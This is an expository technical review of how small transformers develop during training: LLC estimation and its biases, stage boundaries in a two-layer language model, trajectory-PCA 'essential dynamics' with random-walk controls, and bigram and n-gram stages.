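Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a straight slope with gradient g and no curvature. The samples centre on a point downhill from the checkpoint, where the penalty balances the slope, and the estimate becomes

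$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2 \lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

With the language model's settings, the gradient contributes about −4.7‖g‖² to the estimate. A gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.7, slightly more than the fall of 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Curvature would weaken this effect in a real network, but a change in the gradient could in principle produce a fall of this size. A positive estimate does not rule this out, because a positive contribution from curvature can outweigh the negative one from the gradient.

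Cai proposes using the variance of the sampled losses instead of their mean, an approach from earlier work by Toru Imai. The gamma distribution described above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ, without needing the checkpoint's loss. Batch noise inflates the variance, so Cai evaluates each sampled set of weights on several fresh batches, estimates the noise from the differences between batches, and subtracts it. On two toy losses with λ = 1/2, the estimates were 0.58 and 0.43 with this correction, compared with 6.8 and 6.7 without it.

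The two estimators behaved very differently on real training runs. Cai trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and obtained these averages:

| Epoch | Standard estimator | Noise-corrected variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 228 |

At a true minimum and a low enough temperature, both methods should give the LLC. In these runs, they moved in opposite directions over the first 40 epochs. The slope of the loss may explain this, because under the slope formula it lowers the standard estimate and raises the variance estimate by the same amount. The variance estimate is therefore no more accurate than the standard estimate away from a minimum. Its late rise also disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss variation. All of these runs used one network design.

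Evidence suggests that estimates at imperfect minima are still informative. In the toy network of Chen and colleagues, the estimates ranked the plateaus correctly during training. Lau and colleagues found that estimates for deep linear networks remained accurate at weights found by SGD instead of exact minima. They also trained the two-layer language model from ten random seeds and obtained very similar estimates at the end of training.

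Hoogland and colleagues add that their estimates were stable throughout training once the penalty was strong enough. This is weaker evidence, because a strong penalty would stabilise the estimate even if the estimate did not measure degeneracy. The results from trained networks also concern weights near the end of training, whereas the language model's loss was falling quickly during its first stages.

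### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks allow a direct test of the estimates' accuracy because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues ran 545 experiments on random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Some chains diverged, but the estimates otherwise followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range. On a small ReLU network, SGLD estimates agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects its own numerical errors, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples.

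The formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, so it is only a lower bound on the LLC of the solution that Lau and colleagues sampled around. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose LLC they could calculate. They tested the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and more typical ones in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

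SGLD was accurate at the typical solutions but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Such a bias would exaggerate differences in degeneracy between checkpoints without reversing their order. SGLD also diverged in a significant fraction of runs at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero.

RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked solutions by LLC more reliably, which matters more than absolute accuracy for finding training stages. However, it has its own bias and overestimated the LLC at typical solutions.

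No existing proof guarantees that these samplers converge on such networks. The standard proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast to meet this condition when there are two or more layers. The good results on these networks are therefore empirical and still unexplained.

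These tests also used very different settings from those used for the language model. Both groups set γ to 1 and β to 1/ln n, and discarded the first 90% of each chain. Their results show that the estimator can recover a known LLC at low temperatures, but not that it can do so when nβ is hundreds or thousands of times smaller and the penalty is 100 times stronger.

In the test closest to the language model, the true LLC is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked the LLC of an attention head in a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on the Pile. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly, while SGLD could return inaccurate values that looked plausible. Hoogland and colleagues used SGLD, so a plausible estimate does not by itself show that their step size was right.

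In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for a check that does not involve sampling. They used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints. They compressed each checkpoint, for example by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, until its loss had risen by a fixed amount. Weights that need less precision should tolerate more compression.

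Models with a higher estimated LLC were generally harder to compress, as expected. For quantization, compressibility in bits varied linearly with the estimated LLC over a large part of training. Urdshals and colleagues regard this as an independent check on LLC estimates for large transformers, whose true LLCs are unknown.

The agreement between the LLC estimates and the quantization results makes it unlikely that the estimates are merely an artifact of the sampler. But both methods change the weights by a finite amount and measure how much the loss rises, so they should agree even if neither reaches the theoretical limit. The agreement therefore supports using the estimated LLC to compare how sensitive checkpoints are to changes in their weights, which doesn't require an accurate value of λ.

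## Turning the coefficient curve into stage boundaries

Estimating the LLC at many checkpoints gives a curve over training. Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever this curve is flat. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, usually one per 100 steps for the language model.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates. This treats the curve as a random function whose values at nearby steps are strongly correlated, and the fit is a smooth curve that depends mostly on nearby estimates.
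3. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve with respect to ln t, where t is the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero.
5. Also mark a boundary wherever the absolute slope has a local minimum that is below a chosen tolerance.

Marking a stage boundary at a peak or trough in the LLC curve requires no tolerance, because the slope changes sign there and so passes through zero. Between two rising stages, however, the slope can drop close to zero and climb again without reaching it, so researchers have to choose how close to zero counts as a boundary.

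For example, suppose the slope near step 900 is $0.1 + (\ln t - \ln 900)^2$. Its lowest value is 0.1, at step 900, so a tolerance of 0.2 gives a boundary there but a tolerance of 0.05 does not. Requiring the slope to be at a local minimum prevents duplicate boundaries. Without this requirement, a tolerance of 0.2 would mark all six checkpoints from step 700 to step 1,200.

The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from the average loss of weights sampled around it, so the estimated LLC rises when the checkpoint's loss falls faster than that average and drops when the average falls faster. Where the LLC curve is flat, both losses are changing at the same rate, which can be far from zero.

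The Bayesian picture suggests that training pauses near one solution before moving to the next, as it did with the polygons in the toy network of Chen and colleagues. A peak in the LLC curve, however, is flat only for a moment, so it does not show that the model stayed near any particular solution.

### The five stages

Applied to the two-layer language model, the procedure gives four boundaries and therefore five stages:

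| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | LLC change per unit of ln t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | undefined |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | +11.4 |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | −5.9 |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | +12.4 |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | +1.6 |

The last column gives each LLC change divided by the stage's length in log time. LM1 has no value because it starts at step 0, where ln t is undefined.

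The model learns word pairs in LM1 and common short sequences in LM2, then forms the two halves of the induction circuit in LM3 and LM4. Hoogland and colleagues do not interpret LM5.

Most of the change in the estimated LLC and the loss comes early. LM1 and LM2 take up only 13% of the training steps but account for 85% of the LLC's net rise of 57.7 and 79% of the fall in loss. The induction circuit, the best-studied structure in these models, forms during LM3 and LM4, which together account for only about 12% of the net LLC rise and 13% of the fall in loss.

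The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough, so the procedure finds them without a tolerance. The tolerance is for boundaries like those at steps 900 and 17,000, which each separate two rising stages.

### Other runs and a smaller model

Hoogland and colleagues applied the procedure to five training runs with different random seeds. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run. LM5 split into further stages in three of them, but the researchers draw no conclusions from late subdivisions because the LLC estimates are noisy at that point in training.

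The recurrence of LM1 to LM4 is good evidence that the division is not an accident of one run. It is weaker evidence that the division applies to other models, since all five runs used the same architecture and the same kind of training.

The one-layer model provides a partial test. Like the two-layer model, it has a boundary at step 900, where its behaviour changes in the same ways. For example, both models start to use information about token positions. But this is the one-layer model's second boundary and the two-layer model's first. The one-layer model's estimated LLC drops between steps 400 and 900, whereas the two-layer model's rises overall from the start of training to step 900.

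Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this drop closely, but they note that it precedes a visible bump in the loss curve, as the fall in LM3 does in the two-layer model. A one-layer model of this kind cannot form an induction circuit, so a falling LLC is not in itself a sign that one is forming.

### How the settings affect the boundaries

The procedure needs no human judgement once its settings are fixed. Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect its results: checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether to differentiate with respect to t or ln t, and the tolerance.

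Log time matters less than it might seem. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d \ln t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}$$

and since t is positive, both slopes are zero at the same steps. For a given smooth curve, the peak at 6,500 and the trough at 8,500 therefore stay where they are. The choice can only affect boundaries that depend on the tolerance, because multiplying by t changes both the size of the slope and the position of its local minima.

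Log time is used because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. Per 1,000 steps, it rises by an average of 4.0 in LM2, 1.0 in LM4 and 0.05 in LM5. In ordinary time, a tolerance of 0.1 per 1,000 steps would be strict for LM2, but an average stretch of LM5 would count as flat. In log time, LM2 and LM4 rise at nearly the same rate and LM5 still rises about one-seventh as fast as LM2, so a single tolerance is more reasonable.

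However, log time amplifies noise late in training. Suppose sampling error makes an estimate higher by 1 than the estimate 100 steps earlier. Before smoothing, this adds about 9.5 to the slope at step 1,000 but about 300 at step 30,000. The smoothing therefore has to remove far more noise late in training, which may be why the number of late stages varies between runs.

Evenly spaced checkpoints cause the opposite problem early in training. The step number doubles between steps 100 and 200, as it does over the whole of LM4, so the two intervals are equally long in log time. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, there are no estimates inside the early interval and 84 inside LM4. The curve in LM1 would then depend on about ten estimates, although Hoogland and colleagues saved enough checkpoints to calculate ten times as many.

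Too much smoothing could remove LM3 altogether. We can roughly estimate how much by replacing the Gaussian process with a moving average in log time and assuming that the LLC changes at a constant rate within each stage. LM3 is 0.27 units long in log time. The LLC falls by 1.57 during LM3 and rises by about 12 per unit on either side of it. A window 0.4 units wide, centred on LM3, includes enough of the neighbouring rises to cancel the fall. This window runs from about step 6,100 to step 9,100. The real curve flattens near its peak and trough, so the window would have to be somewhat wider.

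If heavy smoothing removed the fall, it would also remove the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500, the only two that don't depend on the choice of tolerance. The smoothed curve would then rise from LM2 straight into LM4, with at most a near-flat stretch between them.

The tolerance also affects the number of stages. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues relaxed the tolerance for the regression transformer, their small model trained to infer linear rules. This added candidate boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which would divide its five stages into nine. They found other evidence for some of the new boundaries. The order of the stages does not depend on the tolerance, but there is no reason to regard five as the natural number of stages for either model.

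### Whether the LLC really falls in LM3

The fall of 1.57 is small, and the only figure that Hoogland and colleagues give for noise between sampler seeds is the standard deviation of 4.2 for the regression transformer. If the language model's estimates were equally noisy and their errors were independent, the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard deviation of

$$4.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 5.9$$

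and a fall of 1.57 would mean nothing. But the errors are not independent, because the chains at every checkpoint share a random seed. If the errors at two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is $4.2\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The fall would be two standard deviations from zero at a correlation of about 0.98.

Such a high correlation is possible for checkpoints that are close together, but we cannot infer it from the regression transformer, which has a different architecture and sampler settings. The Gaussian process also combines about 20 estimates within LM3, which further reduces the noise to the extent that their errors differ. The published noise figure is therefore not enough to determine whether a single run shows a real fall.

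The five training runs are better evidence. LM3 appeared between the same two rising stages in all of them, which would be unlikely to result from random sampling error. A systematic error is still possible. If the gradient grew at this point in every run, it could have biased the estimate downward and produced the same fall each time. The fall is probably a reproducible feature of the estimated LLC, but it is less certain that the theoretical LLC also falls.

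### What other measures show

The simplest alternative is the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues note that the language model's test loss has no clear plateaus. It also falls in all five stages, so its slope keeps the same sign apart from the small bump. With the loss curve, the same procedure would make nearly every boundary depend on a tolerance. The LLC curve has the advantage of changing direction at two of the boundaries.

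The loss is not always so uninformative. In the regression transformer, two of the four boundaries are visible in the loss curve.

Hoogland and colleagues also plot the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, and its slope. They do not use it to set boundaries, but it matters for interpreting the LLC curve. In this architecture, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream every time a later component reads from it. Doubling the embedding and everything the heads write to the stream therefore raises the weight norm without changing the predictions or the theoretical LLC.

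The estimated LLC can still change in this case. The sampler's noise has a fixed size and its penalty has a fixed strength, so it disturbs larger weights less in proportion to their size. The estimate could therefore change as the weights grow or shrink, even if degeneracy stays the same. One test would be to rescale a checkpoint's weights in this way and estimate its LLC again.

The third comparison is with the curvature of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues calculated the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues for the regression transformer, using a batch of 1,024 samples. Curvature and the estimated LLC rose together until about step 20,000, when curvature started to fall. The LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both then fell for a time, but curvature started to rise again near step 120,000 while the LLC continued to fall.

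According to the published paper, the Hessian statistics missed three of the four boundaries in this model, but the first version of the paper counted only two misses. The difference suggests that deciding whether a turn in one curve matches a boundary in another takes some judgement. According to Hoogland and colleagues, the Hessian statistics miss boundaries because they mostly reflect a few directions of high curvature, whereas the LLC also reflects directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

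This comparison treats the LLC boundaries as correct, so it can show that the Hessian boundaries differ from them but not that they are worse. Showing that would require comparing both sets with independent measurements of what the model has learned. The comparison also covers only the regression transformer, and Hessian statistics might follow the estimated LLC more closely at the language model's sampler settings.

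### What the evidence shows about cause

The title of the work changed between versions. A 2024 workshop version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, presents geometry as a way of finding the stages. The title of the longer paper's second preprint version, from February 2025, made the causal claim that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The version published later that year replaced "drives" with "and", and in its abstract Hoogland and colleagues describe their finding as "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development.

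The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The study shows that changes in the estimated LLC coincide with changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. This would happen if degeneracy steered training towards some solutions, but also if the model learned new structures for unrelated reasons and the geometry around its weights changed as a result. The LLC and the model's behaviour depend on the same weights, so large changes in the weights would probably affect both.

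An intervention could help distinguish between these explanations. Olsson and colleagues tested what the phase change requires by altering the attention mechanism. A comparable experiment on degeneracy would make one solution more degenerate without changing what it computes, then test whether training reached that solution sooner or stayed at it longer. Hoogland and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and they write that establishing a causal link also requires theoretical progress on how Bayesian learning relates to training by SGD.

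## Essential dynamics: the training path in function space

The LLC boundaries would be more convincing if a method that ignores the loss landscape also found them. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the language-model study, used such a method, called essential dynamics, alongside the LLC. The name comes from molecular dynamics, where researchers apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the motion of proteins.

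The method represents the model at each checkpoint as a point whose coordinates are its outputs rather than its weights. Training then traces a path through this function space. Hoogland and colleagues looked for places where the path turns in a particular way, and treated such a turn near an LLC boundary as evidence that the boundary is real.

### From outputs to a curve

For the two-layer language model, the method has five steps:

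1. Choose 10,000 tokens at random, each from a different text, and keep them fixed.
2. At each checkpoint, record the model's logit for each of these tokens. This gives a list of 10,000 numbers.
3. Put the lists side by side in a matrix with one column per checkpoint.
4. Apply PCA, which finds the direction in which the columns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keep the first three. A checkpoint's coordinates along them are its scores.
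5. Smooth each score over time and join the results into a curve.

The three components explain 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, so the curve leaves out 22% of it.

Weight changes that don't affect the logits don't move the model's point in function space, which avoids the scaling problem that affects the estimated LLC. However, adding the same number to every logit at a position moves the point without changing the predicted probabilities. Recording log-probabilities instead of logits would avoid this.

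The smoothing replaces each score with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve whose standard deviation grows from 50 to 160 by step 30,000. Hoogland and colleagues don't give a unit for these standard deviations. If the unit is a checkpoint and the checkpoints are 10 steps apart, the initial standard deviation is 500 steps, which could blur much of LM1, a stage that lasts 900 steps.

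### Circles, vertices and forms

The osculating circle at a point on a plane curve is the circle that best fits the curve there. It touches the curve at that point and bends at the same rate, so a tighter bend has a smaller circle. As the point moves along the curve, the circle's centre traces a path called the evolute.

Take the parabola (t, 1 − t²), whose top is at (0, 1). Its evolute is

$$\left(-4t^3,\ \tfrac{1}{2} - 3t^2\right)$$

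As t goes from −1/2 to 0, the centre climbs from (1/2, −1/4) to (0, 1/2), then descends on the other side. The sharp point where it reverses is a cusp of the evolute, and the matching point on the parabola, (0, 1), is a vertex.

Near a vertex, the curve behaves almost as if it were orbiting the centre of the circle. The squared distance from the parabola to (0, 1/2) is

$$t^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + t^4$$

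so moving from t = 0 to t = 0.1 changes the distance only from 0.5 to 0.5001. The distance to the origin changes about fifty times as much. Formally, the first three derivatives of the squared distance are zero at a vertex, whereas at an ordinary point of a curve only the first two are.

The training curve itself can also have a cusp, where it stops and continues in another direction. This is a limiting case in which the circle has shrunk to a point. For example, the curve (t², t³) has a cusp at the origin, and its squared distance from the origin is t⁴ + t⁶, which again has no terms below the fourth power.

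A turn in a single plot may be an accident of the projection, so Hoogland and colleagues plot all three pairs of components and look for a form, which is a training step together with a point that has three coordinates. At that step, every plot must show either a vertex whose circle is centred on the point or a cusp at the point.

They suggest that a form could arise when some inputs have a heuristic that is imperfect but easy to learn. The model quickly approaches the heuristic on those inputs, then moves past it as it learns everything else. The loss falls throughout, but the distance to the heuristic has a flat minimum. On this hypothesis, forms are the equivalent of critical points for a model whose loss never levels off, because each form concerns only part of the data.

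Taken literally, however, the definition requires the whole curve to stop. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the squared distances from the form along each component. If every plot has a vertex or cusp, the first three derivatives of $d_1 + d_2$, $d_1 + d_3$ and $d_2 + d_3$ are all zero. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives $2d_1$, so the same is true of $d_1$ alone, and likewise of the others. Writing $y_1$ for the first score and $q_1$ for the form's coordinate, the first two derivatives give

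$$(y_1 - q_1)\,y_1' = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (y_1')^2 + (y_1 - q_1)\,y_1'' = 0$$

The second equation makes $y_1'$ zero if $y_1$ equals $q_1$, and the first equation makes it zero otherwise. All three scores must therefore be stationary at the same moment, but Hoogland and colleagues report seeing no such stop in the full path.

Their appendix also gives a looser definition, which requires only that the distance in all three dimensions together be flat to the same order. This is too easy to satisfy, because it sets three conditions on the three coordinates of the centre, and almost every point on a twisted curve in three dimensions has a centre that meets them. The forms in real data must lie somewhere between the two definitions, so finding one means judging how closely the circles have to agree.

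### Two forms near two boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues found two forms in the language model and four in the regression transformer. The range in the table is the period when they judge the curve to be orbiting the form.

| Model | Form at step | Range | LLC boundary it is said to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7,000 | 6,500 to 10,000 | 6,500 |
| Language model | 17,700 | 17,500 to 25,000 | 17,000 |
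| Regression transformer | 2,500 | 1,800 to 2,600 | 1,000 |
| Regression transformer | 34,500 | 30,000 to 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Regression transformer | 106,100 | 90,000 to 125,000 | 126,000 |
| Regression transformer | 168,900 | 150,000 to 190,000 | none |

In the language model, the two forms come 500 and 700 steps after LLC boundaries. The other two boundaries, at 900 and 8,500, have no corresponding form. This is not strong evidence against the boundary at 900, because LM1 lasts less than 2% of training and smoothing could hide a turn there. The trough at 8,500 lies inside the range of the first form, so the method combines the start and end of LM3 into one turn.

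The agreement is also fairly weak evidence. The search left out LM5, which makes up two-thirds of the run. If two forms were placed at random within the first 18,000 steps, each would have about a 31% chance of falling within 700 steps of one of the four boundaries, and there would be about a 10% chance that both did. The match is even looser in the regression transformer, where the first form occurs at two and a half times the step number of its boundary.

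### What the two forms contain

A form is a point in function space, so it can be turned back into a list of 10,000 logits. Hoogland and colleagues interpreted each form by looking at the tokens with the most extreme values.

The first form gives high values mainly to tokens that begin with a space, and so start a new word. Many of the lowest values belong to tokens that continue a word. As the model moves towards this form, it becomes more likely to end the current word. The researchers informally describe this as a heuristic that words should be short.

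The second form gives high values to tokens that complete a repeated pair, the pattern that an induction circuit predicts. In one example, from a text about a mission to Europa, the tokenizer splits "Europa" into several tokens, and the form gives a high value to the correct continuation when the name returns 56 tokens later. Oddly, the first five examples of the lowest values all involve repeats of the symbol that replaces unreadable characters.

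The second interpretation is more informative. The first form has coordinates (99, −5, 14), so the first principal component accounts for 98% of its squared length. The preference for new words is therefore mostly a property of that component, which describes the whole run, and gives little information about step 7,000 in particular. The researchers note that the first form and this component closely resemble each other. The second form, at (−21, 33, 30), mixes all three components, so its link to repeated pairs does not come from the second component alone. It also appears at about the time the induction heads finish forming.

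### Random motion also produces turns

PCA can produce smooth, regular turns from data with no stages at all. Suppose that all 10,000 logits drifted in small, independent random steps. Carroll and colleagues explain that the scores would then be cosine waves, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved in 2018 for walks in discrete steps. With training time rescaled to run from θ = 0 to θ = π, the first three scores are proportional to

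$$\cos\theta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\theta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\cos 3\theta$$

Points far apart in time differ most, so the first component separates early from late, and the second separates the middle from both ends. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting the second score against the first gives a parabola with its vertex halfway through training.

In a high-dimensional random walk, component k also explains a fixed share of the variance, 6/(π²k²), which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. The language model's shares were 56%, 15% and 7%. Three components explaining most of the variance is therefore no sign of a simple underlying structure, though the similarity doesn't mean that training is a random walk.

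Processes other than pure random walks have similar scores. Hoogland and colleagues cite the 2018 work and a 2023 paper by Shinn for the same result in randomly varying processes that are pulled back towards an average. Carroll and colleagues add that other processes whose successive states are similar can give distorted versions of the same waves. A random walk at constant speed, recorded at even intervals, would turn at step 25,000 of a 50,000-step run. If a model's outputs change fastest at the beginning, the turn would come earlier, so a turn near step 7,000 does not rule out this explanation.

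According to Hoogland and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues were the first to use trajectory PCA on transformers, and saw a turn in the first two components in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The turn was a sharp point in their plots because they had few checkpoints. With more closely spaced checkpoints, it became the rounded turn of the first form. Hoogland and colleagues infer that the method could work at much larger scales. But a random walk also turns once in these two components, so seeing the turn in models of different sizes is weak evidence that they share a stage of learning.

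### The authors' reply and a stronger control

Hoogland and colleagues were aware of the problem. They state that wave-like scores should be the null hypothesis and that a turning point alone does not establish a developmental event. They offer four reasons to think that their forms are real:

- The scores resemble the waves of a random walk only during parts of training.
- A form requires vertices or cusps in all three plots at the same time.
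- The squared distance from the unsmoothed outputs to each form has a flat bottom.
- At each form, every score should either be stationary or equal the form's coordinate, and this roughly holds.

Requiring the plots to agree excludes an ideal random walk, but only narrowly. Halfway through such a walk, the plot of components 1 and 2 has a vertex, and by symmetry so does the plot of components 2 and 3. The plot of components 1 and 3 has no vertex there because the curve is momentarily straight. Two of the three turns therefore coincide automatically, and a walk with uneven speed might bring the third close enough to meet the requirement.

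The flat bottoms are weaker evidence because the form's coordinates came from circles fitted to the smoothed curve, and nearly every point on a twisted path has some centre from which the distance to the path is equally flat.

The model's score on the second component matches the second form's to the nearest whole number (33 for both). On the first component, however, the model is at 109 compared with 99 for the first form, and at −31 compared with −21 for the second. Hoogland and colleagues give no threshold for how large a gap would count against a form. Matching values would not be enough to show an exact form, since every score would also have to stop changing.

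For comparison, they plot the scores of a simulated random walk with 10,000 dimensions and 5,000 steps. A better control would use simulated paths with the same distances between successive checkpoints and the same similarity between neighbouring moves as the actual run, but otherwise random directions. A second set of paths could represent smooth drift, with every logit moving steadily from its first value to its last at its own rate.

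Researchers would then apply the same PCA, smoothing and search for forms to thousands of these paths, with a fixed rule for how closely the circles must agree. If the paths often produced forms as exact as the real ones and as close to LLC boundaries, the real forms would not be evidence for the boundaries. Repeating the analysis on runs with other random seeds would test whether the same forms appear with the same content.

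### Later versions and later use

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the retitled revision of the study, divides training into stages using the LLC alone. The version published in 2025 omits the essential dynamics analysis.

Carroll and colleagues later used the method to study transformers that infer linear rules. They trained 24 models, each with a different number of rules, from a single rule to an unlimited supply. They recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences, all generated by a rule that appeared in every finite set of rules. They then applied PCA to all the training paths together, which they call joint trajectory PCA.

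To give the plot fixed reference points, they calculated what two ideal predictors would output on the same sequences and marked both in the plane of the first two components. One predictor uses ridge regression and the other relies on a memorised set of rules. They did not include these points in the PCA, yet the second component tracks the difference between them.

With few rules, the path went straight to the memorising predictor, and with 362 or more it went to ridge regression and stayed there. With 16 to 128 rules, it went to the memorising predictor via ridge regression. The model trained on 128 rules, for example, had its lowest loss on new rules at step 14,700. The turns in the second component coincided with the minima in loss on new rules.

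Carroll and colleagues say they interpret the turns as meaningful only because the loss on new rules shows the same trend. The comparison between models also supports this interpretation, since an artefact common to all time-ordered data would not by itself explain why the path bends more as the number of rules grows. However, the plot's two components explain only 27.5% of the variance, and the curves changed noticeably when the researchers used evenly spaced checkpoints instead of a set with more from early in training.

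The language model's path could also have landmarks. A table of bigram frequencies assigns a log-probability to each of the 10,000 chosen tokens, so it is a point in the same kind of space. If the model learns bigrams first, its path should move toward that point and then turn away near step 900, the boundary where essential dynamics detected no form.

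## The bigram and n-gram stages

The bigram frequencies in the training text show what a model would predict if it used only the current token. Hoogland and colleagues measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from these frequencies throughout training. The measurement uses the model's predicted probabilities directly, so it doesn't depend on PCA or on the sampler that estimates the LLC.

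### The bigram score in LM1

Let $\tilde q(t' \mid t)$ be the fraction of times that token t′ followed token t in the training data. The bigram score at position k is the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's prediction:

$$B_k = -\sum_{t'} \tilde q(t' \mid t_k)\,\ln p(t' \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

The model receives the whole context, but the frequencies depend only on the current token $t_k$. Hoogland and colleagues averaged the score over one position in each of 5,000 texts, and used the same texts and positions at every checkpoint.

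Cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the bigram frequencies, which is the lowest score any model could achieve. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the prediction matches the frequencies exactly and positive otherwise.

The score reached its minimum, 0.3 nats above the floor, at step 900, the boundary between LM1 and LM2. That gap means the model's probabilities for the tokens in the bigram table were about 26% too low, as a geometric mean weighted by frequency. The model may be unable to match the table exactly, because its logits come from a 256-dimensional residual stream, which is too narrow to store an arbitrary 5,000 by 5,000 table.

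To see what had improved, the researchers compared the logits for the correct next token before and after the stage. The gains in LM1 included completing words that the small vocabulary splits into two tokens, such as "te/ll", "ab/out", "mot/ion" and "strugg/le".

The LLC procedure does not use bigram counts, so the match at step 900 independently supports that boundary. This support is valuable because the LLC curve only flattens there, without changing direction, and the essential dynamics analysis showed no form nearby.

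### Why the score rises again

After step 900, the bigram score rises while the loss on real text keeps falling, as expected when a model starts to use more context.

Suppose that token A comes before B half the time and before C the other half, and that earlier words usually reveal which is coming. A model that uses only the current token gives each a probability of 0.5. Its loss and its bigram score are both ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A better model uses the earlier words and gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its loss falls to 0.11, but its bigram score rises to

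$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.1 \approx 1.20$$

Averaged over all texts that end in A, the better model's probability for B is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, the same as in the bigram table. More generally, if a model predicts the true probabilities given the full context, averaging its predictions over all contexts that end in the same token gives the bigram distribution for that token.

Researchers could apply this test to the language model, but Hoogland and colleagues do not report doing so. Still, the test loss fell by another 1.22 nats in LM2, which would be surprising if the model had simply lost what it learned in LM1.

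Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found a similar pattern in the Pythia models. They generated text from a bigram table, so that each token depended only on the one before it, and measured each checkpoint's loss on this text. The loss reached a trough between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. They speculate that the rise is a form of "catastrophic forgetting", in which more sophisticated features eclipse the early statistics.

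Bigram prediction is the best possible strategy on this artificial text, so the rise is a real decline in performance. The weights may still store the pair frequencies, because a model that relies on longer patterns will also apply them to the artificial text, where they make its predictions worse. The later fall is probably due to in-context learning of the pair frequencies. However, Belrose and colleagues saw this kind of learning on bigram text only after step 8,000 in the largest model, so it may not explain the start of the fall.

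### Token positions and n-grams in LM2

A model has to know the positions of earlier tokens to predict from sequences longer than a pair. Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by setting its positional embedding to zero and measuring the test loss again at 13 positions in the context, from the first to the 1,000th. Before step 900, this barely changed the loss at any position. From then on, it raised the loss by a growing amount.

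Removing the positional embedding has no effect in LM1, which is strong evidence that the model was not yet using positions. The size of the later effect is harder to interpret because, once the heads have adapted to the embedding, removing it also disrupts their other computations. The rise in loss may therefore overstate how much the model gains from the positional information itself.

The positional embedding had started to change before the model depended on it. In a PCA of the 1,024 position vectors, the first component explained 2 or 3% of the variance at step 400, roughly half at step 800, and 94.2% at step 6,400. By the end of LM2, the vectors therefore lay close to a line, perhaps a curved one, in the 256-dimensional space.

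This arrangement makes it easy for a head to attend to recent tokens. If the vectors are evenly spaced along a straight line, they can add a term cj to the attention score for position j, where c is a constant. The softmax turns this term into a factor of $e^{cj}$. With c = ln 2 and nothing else affecting the scores, the attention weights are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, halving with each step back. A single head can then combine information from several recent tokens, which it must do to learn n-grams by itself.

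To measure n-gram learning, Hoogland and colleagues needed a list of common n-grams. They took the entries of the full GPT-2 vocabulary, which lists frequent strings roughly in order of how common they are, and split them with their own 5,000-token vocabulary. For each n, they kept the first 1,000 entries that split into n tokens. The n-gram score is

$$\frac{\text{average loss on the } n\text{th token of ordinary texts}}{\text{average loss on the last token of the common } n\text{-grams}}$$

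For example, suppose the model's loss on the third token is 5 nats in ordinary text and 4 nats in the common 3-grams, which gives a score of 1.25. If the losses later fall to 4 nats and 1 nat, the score rises to 4, because the model has improved on both but far more on the common 3-grams.

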